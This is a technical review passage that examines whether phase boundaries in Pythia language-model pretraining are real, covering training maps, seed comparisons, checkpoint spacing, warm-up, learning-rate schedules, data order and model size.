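Measures of predictions, representations and weights place the phase boundaries of a Pythia run at different steps. The boundaries roughly coincide over the first 2,000 steps, when nearly everything about a small model is changing, but hardly coincide after that. Even the early agreement is weaker evidence of distinct phases than it looks, because a logarithmic axis, uneven gaps between checkpoints and the learning-rate schedule can each produce a boundary where the model itself has none.

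### The boundaries on one scale

| Measure and boundary | Model size | Steps | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between seeds starts to fall; to rise; to fall again | 14M–410M | 16; 256; 2,000 | 0.03; 0.5; 4.2 |
| RankMe reaches its low point | 160M, 410M, 2.8B | 32–256 | 0.07–0.5 |
| Deep-layer states enter the working phase | 1.4B | 256–512 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Induction scores rise | 70M–6.9B | 390–1,000 | 0.8–2.1 |
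| Unembedding matrix reorganises | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 512–1,600 | 1.1–3.4 |
| Probes start to improve; level off | 14M–410M | 1,000; 10,000 | 2.1; 21 |
| Agreement between seeds' answers peaks; levels off | 14M–410M | 1,000; 10,000 | 2.1; 21 |
| Self-consistency levels off; rises again | 14M–410M | 1,000; 10,000 | 2.1; 21 |
| Training map changes state | 14M | 5,000; 38,000; 72,000; 108,000 | 10; 80; 151; 226 |
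| | 31M | 7,000; 42,000; 69,000; 104,000 | 15; 88; 145; 218 |
| | 70M | 6,000; 28,000; 58,000; 94,000 | 13; 59; 122; 197 |
| | 160M | 2,000; 18,000; 61,000; 100,000 | 4; 38; 128; 210 |
| | 410M | 18,000; 35,000; 73,000; 114,000 | 38; 73; 153; 239 |
| Accuracy falls | 14M–160M | somewhere in 10,000–100,000 | 21–210 |
| Data contribution peaks; opposing examples increase | 1.4B | 40,000; 70,000 | 84; 147 |
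| RankMe falls slightly on the Pile | 2.8B | 100,000–143,000 | 210–300 |

(The n-gram phases have no row because Michaelov and colleagues give no fixed steps for them.)

Seven of these measures have a boundary between steps 256 and 1,600, within the first 1.1% of training, and RankMe reaches its low point by step 256. The changes overlap but don't all happen at the same step. The seeds are closest at step 256 when compared by KL divergence, and near step 1,000, after four times as much text, when compared by their answers. The learning rate also peaks in this stretch, at the end of the warm-up. He and colleagues put the end of the warm-up at step 1,430, 1% of the way through the run. Van der Wal and colleagues put it near step 2,000, perhaps because that is the first public checkpoint after the peak.

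He and colleagues also formally tested whether changes coincide, though only within the unembedding matrix. They measured six kinds of change in the matrix, such as how far its features rotate, and shifted each series in time independently. In the real data, the six kinds of change coincided between steps 512 and 1,600 more closely than in nearly all the shifted versions (p = 0.005 at 160M and 1B, 0.04 at 6.9B). The result was not significant in OLMo-2-7B (p = 0.12). No comparable test seems to exist for measures as different as RankMe and agreement between seeds.

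There is less evidence for a boundary at step 10,000. All three measures with a boundary there come from van der Wal and colleagues, and two of them rely on answers that the researchers didn't test between steps 3,000 and 13,000. Neither RankMe nor the KL divergence between seeds has a known boundary there.

The later boundaries do not clearly coincide. The training maps change state at about 60,000 to 70,000 steps, close to when opposing examples become more common in the 1.4B model, but no training map exists for that model. A near match could also easily occur by chance, because when a map's boundaries are about 35,000 steps apart, any step between two of them is within about 18,000 steps of one.

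### How a training map divides a run

A training map starts from statistics of the weights. For every checkpoint, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 numbers:

- two measures of the size of the weights (the L1 and L2 norms) and their ratio
- the mean, median and variance of the weights, and the same for the biases
- the average trace of the weight matrices, their average spectral norm and the ratio of the two
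- the mean and variance of the singular values

They then fitted a hidden Markov model. This kind of model assumes that a run is in one of a fixed number of states at each checkpoint, that every state has its own typical statistics, and that the next state depends only on the current one. For statistics x₁ to x_T and states s₁ to s_T, the joint probability is

p(s₁) p(x₁ | s₁) × Π p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) p(xₜ | sₜ),

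with the product running from t = 2 to T. The fitting procedure adjusts the typical statistics and the chances of switching until the observed numbers are as probable as possible. The result is a label for each checkpoint, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, and the sequence of labels is the training map.

Van der Wal and colleagues write that they standardised the statistics across seeds for each checkpoint. Taken literally, this would remove every change that the seeds share, so the maps could not show the seeds changing state together. They presumably standardised over whole runs instead.

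In the text beside their results, van der Wal and colleagues place the first change of state near step 1,000, the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last near step 100,000. Only the last agrees with their table, where the second change comes no earlier than step 18,000 and the third no earlier than step 58,000. Their later discussion uses ranges that fit the table, so the earlier passage probably contains an error. Similarly, the heading for the "critical" learning phase gives steps 10,000 to 100,000, but the text below it places most of the learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

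At every model size except 410M, the steps at which the states change vary little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3,500 steps. Smooth change could also produce this consistency, so it does not establish that the phases are distinct. If a statistic rises steadily from 0 to 100 over a run, a five-state model fits it best by dividing the rise into five nearly equal stretches, with typical values of about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Every seed with the same steady rise would then change state at the same steps, even though the statistic rises at the same rate there as everywhere else.

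In the 14M map, the first state lasts 5,000 steps and the other four are nearly equal in length, at about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. The lengths are less even at other model sizes. At 160M, for example, the second state lasts only 16,000 steps and each later one about 40,000, which suggests that the weights' statistics change faster early on.

The number of states also doesn't show how many phases there are. Van der Wal and colleagues used five at every size to make the sizes comparable, and because five gave close to the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Elgaar and Amiri tried every number from 1 to 20 on their own Pythia runs, and five was best on two such criteria. But these criteria measure how efficiently a given number of flat pieces describes the curves, and even a smooth curve has a best number of pieces.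 Fitting the same model to artificial statistics that drift smoothly would show how many states result when there are no phases.

The hidden Markov model also treats checkpoints as evenly spaced, whether they are one step apart or a thousand. Of the 154 checkpoints, 134 come from step 10,000 or later, so the early period has little weight in the fit. This may be why the maps mostly don't show the cluster of changes before step 2,000.

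### The two unstable runs

Van der Wal and colleagues standardised the final accuracy of the ten runs at each size on four tests and looked for scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. The only outliers were the two runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. Their maps are also the only ones with forks, meaning that the run returns to an earlier state. All the other runs go through the states in order.

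In the stable 410M runs, the L2 norm, the median bias and the variance of the weights each fell by half a standard deviation or less as the runs moved from state 2 to state 3. The unstable runs entered state 2 early and never reached state 3. They jumped to state 4 while the average spectral norm rose by 1.4 standard deviations and the variance of the singular values rose by 1.7. When their performance dropped, the variance of the singular values fell by about 3 standard deviations and the runs returned to state 0.

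The forks are better evidence of a real shift than the ordinary changes of state are, because smooth change in one direction cannot produce a return to an earlier state. Seed 3 also stands out on a different measure. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* finds that the kinds of text that move this run towards its final weights change over time differently from those in the other 410M runs.

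The 410M maps remain irregular even without the two unstable runs. The first change of state then comes at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. Since step numbers cannot be negative, at least one of the remaining runs must have changed state far later than most.

### Whether maps predict final performance

Van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spends in each state and used linear regression to predict final accuracy from the counts. At 410M, the regression explained 99% of the variance between seeds. They conclude that the maps contain enough information to predict which runs will underperform.

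Two of the ten runs account for nearly all of this. The paper prints ten numbers, one per seed, and calls them regression coefficients, but a regression on state counts has one coefficient per state. The numbers are probably the fitted scores, because they add up to zero and their variance is almost exactly what the fitted scores should have. They are −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. Giving those eight runs the same score would reduce the variation by only 0.3%. The maps therefore separate the damaged runs from the healthy ones, but this fit is no evidence that they can rank healthy runs.

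With so few runs, the counts can also explain much of the variance by chance. The five counts always add up to the number of checkpoints, so only four are independent. Four columns of random numbers would on average explain 4/9, or 44%, of the variance between ten runs. At the other sizes, which have no outliers, the counts explained 75% (14M), 64% (31M), 41% (70M) and 3% (160M). Even the 75% isn't statistically significant with ten runs.

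Maps of the 410M runs built with states from the 31M, 70M or 160M runs gave similar results, explaining 96% to 97% of the variance, but maps built with states from the 14M runs explained only 18%. Van der Wal and colleagues call this a "zero-shot" prediction. The term fits the maps, since their states come from another model, but Van der Wal and colleagues fitted the regression to the same ten 410M runs whose scores it predicts. A real test would predict runs that were not used to fit the regression, and would include more than two failures.

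The maps are not yet useful as an early warning either. The unstable runs left the normal sequence of states long before their scores fell, but a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%), by which point a developer could test the model directly.

### What axes and checkpoint spacing can create

The two learning phases that van der Wal and colleagues name run from step 10³ to 10⁴ and from 10⁴ to 10⁵. These boundaries are the labelled marks on a logarithmic axis, which can make a curve without phases appear to have them. Suppose a model has made a share 1 − e^(−t/5,000) of its total improvement by step t. Each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so no step begins a new phase. On a linear axis, the curve rises immediately and gradually levels off. On a logarithmic axis, it looks flat until about step 500, where it reaches 10%, then steep,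 then flat again after about step 11,500, where it reaches 90%. A reader would see a phase that starts near step 1,000 and ends near step 10,000.

However, a curve that falls and then rises on a logarithmic axis also does so on a linear one, so the strongest boundaries are those at which a measure changes direction: the turns near steps 256 and 2,000 in the KL divergence between seeds, the low point of RankMe, the peak in the effect of word frequency, and the late minimum of the loss in small models. The steps at which probes start to improve or level off depend much more on how researchers plot and read the curve.

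Uneven gaps between checkpoints also distort any measure that compares one checkpoint with the next. In Pythia, the gaps double at first and stay at 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onwards. A model that moved at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up until about step 1,000 and then change steadily. The angles between successive probes in PolyPythias follow this pattern until about step 10,000, so the growing gaps, along with the warm-up, may explain part of their early rise.

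*The Ignition Index* (2026) shows how the choice of checkpoints can affect a formal test. It fits an index to the accuracy of probes across the layers of Pythia-410M, at 19 checkpoints whose step numbers roughly double from 1 to 143,000. A change-point algorithm, which looks for the best place to split a series, put a break at step 256, where the average index rises by 67%. That rise is sharp, but step 256 is also the middle checkpoint, where such an algorithm would split even a steady rise. Repeating the test with other sets of checkpoints would show whether the break stays at step 256.

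Results can also depend on whether the analysis includes the earliest checkpoints. For Pythia-1B's unembedding matrix, He and colleagues found that 24% of the features peak early and then decay. When they started the analysis at step 256 instead of step 0, the share fell to 0.02%.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, avoided the problem of uneven gaps by comparing checkpoints at fixed distances. The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, was trained on about 2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. For each of 169 elements of Python grammar, such as a `for` loop, Wilam found the 5% of neurons that respond to it most strongly and measured how many dropped out of this set over a given number of steps. Wilam estimated the noise from two independent samples of prompts. In all 169 cases, the set was still changing at the last checkpoint.

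Wilam also checked whether the method would have detected a set that stopped changing, by inserting artificial stops into the data. The method found 99% of the abrupt stops and at least 99% of the gradual stops that came before 500 billion tokens. Studies that report phases in Pythia could use the same kind of check on smooth data, with and without artificial boundaries.

### Whether warm-up creates the early phases

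Nearly all the early boundaries in Pythia fall within or close to the warm-up, so the rising learning rate might produce them. He and colleagues tested this for the unembedding matrix by training 31M-parameter models that differed in only one setting. Halving the warm-up from 1,430 to 715 steps left the typical peak of the matrix's features at step 64.

The test does not rule out an effect of the warm-up. Halving the warm-up doubles the learning rate at every step up to 715. In the same set of runs, a fourfold increase in the learning rate of this matrix moved the peak by one checkpoint. If a doubling has half that effect, it would move the peak by half a checkpoint, which is too little to detect. The researchers also trained only one run with the shorter warm-up.

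Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, found an early change that a long warm-up cannot have created. They trained Llama-style models with 93 and 170 million parameters and measured sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. In the simplest case, training is stable only if

learning rate < 2 / sharpness.

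At a sharpness of 1,000 the learning rate limit is 0.002, and at 100 it is 0.02. Sharpness was very high after the first update and then fell quickly, even when a warm-up of only 16 steps made the loss spike and then stall. Among longer warm-ups, the best length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate, except at the highest rate tested.

Because these are experiments, they support the causal claim that the sharp early landscape makes high learning rates unstable and that a warm-up prevents the damage. They do not show that falling sharpness causes the shift from word frequencies to context. A good test would be to change the warm-up for the models of Zhou and colleagues and check whether the n-gram phases move.

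The training text seems to be another cause of the early phases. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes controlled experiments on questions such as which of two countries is larger. In ordinary text, a few names are very common and most are rare. The experiments show that this imbalance drives a phase in which models rely on how common the names are, though they tested only this kind of question.

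### How the learning rate makes late training look stable

After the warm-up, Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and found that the later landscape depends mainly on the learning rate divided by the batch size. This ratio sets how strongly the randomness of individual batches shakes the weights. They changed it in several ways at the same point in training:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Ratio | Loss afterwards |
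|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 16 | Unchanged | 1/16 | Same curve |
| Unchanged | Multiplied by 16 | 1/16 | Same curve |
| Divided by 4 | Multiplied by 4 | 1/16 | Same curve |
| Divided by 4 | Unchanged | 1/4 | Different curve |

This is good evidence that the ratio controls late training, at least in these models. In Pythia the batch size stays constant and the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, so the ratio also falls tenfold. That would make neighbouring checkpoints differ less late in the run, even if the model had as much left to learn as before.

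A learning rate schedule can also create an abrupt boundary. Training often settles at the edge of stability, where sharpness is about as high as the learning rate allows. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that, with a peak learning rate of 0.002, most checkpoints before a sudden drop in the rate were at the edge. After a cut to 60%, 45% or 30% of the peak, none were. When the rate fell gradually, the transition took longer, roughly in proportion to the length of the decay.

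The final learning rate affects effective rank as well. In Kulkarni and colleagues' small OLMo-style models, runs that ended at a higher learning rate had higher loss and lower effective rank in the last layer's representations. Late changes in RankMe may therefore depend partly on the learning rate schedule. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that the structure of an OLMo model's embeddings differs between checkpoints while the learning rate is high and converges as it falls to zero. That comparison follows a single model, so it shows only a correlation.

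In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate early settling from the effect of the schedule more clearly. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and Llama-style models with 0.5 and 2 billion. At each step they divided the singular values of a weight matrix by their sum and measured how much the resulting shares changed. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the change per step fell from about 0.01 to about 0.0001 around step 1,000, as the loss began to fall more slowly.

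The learning rate had not begun to decay by then, so decay cannot explain the early settling. The same pattern appeared with three kinds of schedule and two optimisers. Later changes did follow the schedule. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at step 10,200 and again at step 15,300, the shares immediately changed less and the loss started to fall faster. In a run with a constant rate followed by a decay, the change per step stayed level until the decay began.

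Zhang and colleagues trace the early settling to the growth of the weights. When the weights in a matrix are ten times larger, an update of the same size changes their proportions only a tenth as much. They prove that this leads to settling in a one-layer model with a single attention head, but the proof doesn't cover the models they trained, and it relies on several assumptions, including that the weights keep growing.

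Their experiments support a causal effect of the learning rate on how fast the singular values change, but the link between settled singular values and slow learning is a correlation. The run with weight decay goes against this link, since its singular values changed more and its final loss was lower. Zhang and colleagues say that lower learning rates help because they tighten the limit on change, and that weight decay helps because it loosens the same limit. Because their account fits both outcomes equally well, it cannot predict which will occur.

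They also report that, measured by cosine similarity, the singular values approach their final pattern well before the weights do. Some of this lead comes from the measure, because singular values are positive and sorted by size, and any two such lists have a fairly high cosine similarity. For example, the cosine between (4, 3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) is 0.91, whereas two unrelated weight matrices have a cosine near zero.

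In OpenCoder, where the learning rate doesn't decay, the loss at positions where Python's grammar dictates the next token still reached its floor within the first 4% of training. Wilam could measure this for only 16 of the 169 elements. The sets of neurons also changed more slowly as training went on. Between checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart, the share of neurons replaced, beyond the noise, fell from 53% to 35%. So training can slow down without learning rate decay, although the neurons involved never stop changing.

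In a side branch of the same run, where the learning rate decayed, the neurons changed more slowly for all 169 elements. The developers changed the mix of training text at the same time, so Wilam does not attribute the slowing to the learning rate.

### What changes when the text comes in a different order

Elgaar and Amiri kept the model, schedule and text samples fixed and changed only the order of the samples. They fitted one hidden Markov model to all their 14M-parameter runs, with three seeds for each order. Runs ordered by word frequency spent longer in one of the middle states, and runs ordered by age of acquisition or verb variety spent longer in the next state.

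Only the data order differed between runs, so this result supports a causal effect of data order on the time spent in each state. It is weaker evidence that the states are the same phases of learning across runs. A joint fit uses the same five states for every run, and runs that changed smoothly at different speeds would also pass through those states in the same order.

The experiment cannot show which property of the order matters. Sorting by word frequency puts much of the computer code early in training and much of the ordinary web text late, so the kind of text changes along with its difficulty. Sorting the samples within each source would separate the two effects.

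Text order most clearly affects the late collapse of the unembedding matrix in small models. With randomly ordered text, the measure of collapse rose and the loss got worse at about the same time. The measure rose much less when the text was sorted from low to high scores. Elgaar and Amiri also trained a 31M model on text sorted from high to low verb variety. The measure then rose earlier and higher than with the ascending order, but stayed well below its level with the random order.

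All these runs had the same architecture, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, so none of these factors alone is enough to cause the late collapse of the matrix. The result also means that this late phase, unlike the ordered sequence of states, can largely be removed by experiment.

### Whether smaller models are slower

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* suggests that smaller models go through similar phases more slowly. It defines the contribution of a training update as the reduction in squared distance to the final weights θ*:

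contribution = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖².

The researchers estimated how much each sampled text contributed in six Pythia sizes and several PolyPythias runs. In the 1.4B model, the average contribution peaked near step 40,000. Texts whose updates moved the weights away from their final values made up 1% or less of the sample for most of the first 70,000 steps. Their share rose to about 6% near step 90,000 and was 8% to 10% at the end of training.

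Part of the late fall follows from the definition. If the final weight is 10, a move from 4 to 5 reduces the squared distance to it by 11, but a move from 8 to 9 reduces it by only 3. The rise up to step 40,000 needs another explanation, because the learning rate and the remaining distance are both larger earlier in the run. The increase in opposing texts fits what Kishino and colleagues found, which is that the weights later move much like a random walk, in which an update has little relation to where the run ends.

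The evidence about model size comes from difficult texts, defined as those to which the finished 12B model gives a low probability. In the 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models, these texts contribute a larger share in the middle of training. In the 70M and 160M models, their share grows only towards the end. The paper gives one possible interpretation, that the smaller models go through the same phases more slowly, but does not claim to have shown a cause.

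The effect of model size depends on the measure. Larger Pythia models generally enter the n-gram phases earlier, but probe scores follow almost the same course over time at every size from 14M to 410M. The training maps show no consistent order by size. The 160M model first changes state before the 14M model does, and the 410M model is the last to do so. The smaller Pythia models were also trained with higher peak learning rates, so differences between sizes do not come from size alone.

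The contribution measure depends heavily on where a run stops. When the researchers used step 120,000 as the endpoint instead of step 143,000, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.57, and with step 70,000 it was −0.17. A small model trained for longer might therefore show different phases over the same 143,000 steps. Extending a 70M run to several hundred thousand steps, with a constant learning rate after the warm-up, would show whether the late shift towards difficult text is a delayed version of the shift in larger models or a result of measuring contributions against the end of training.
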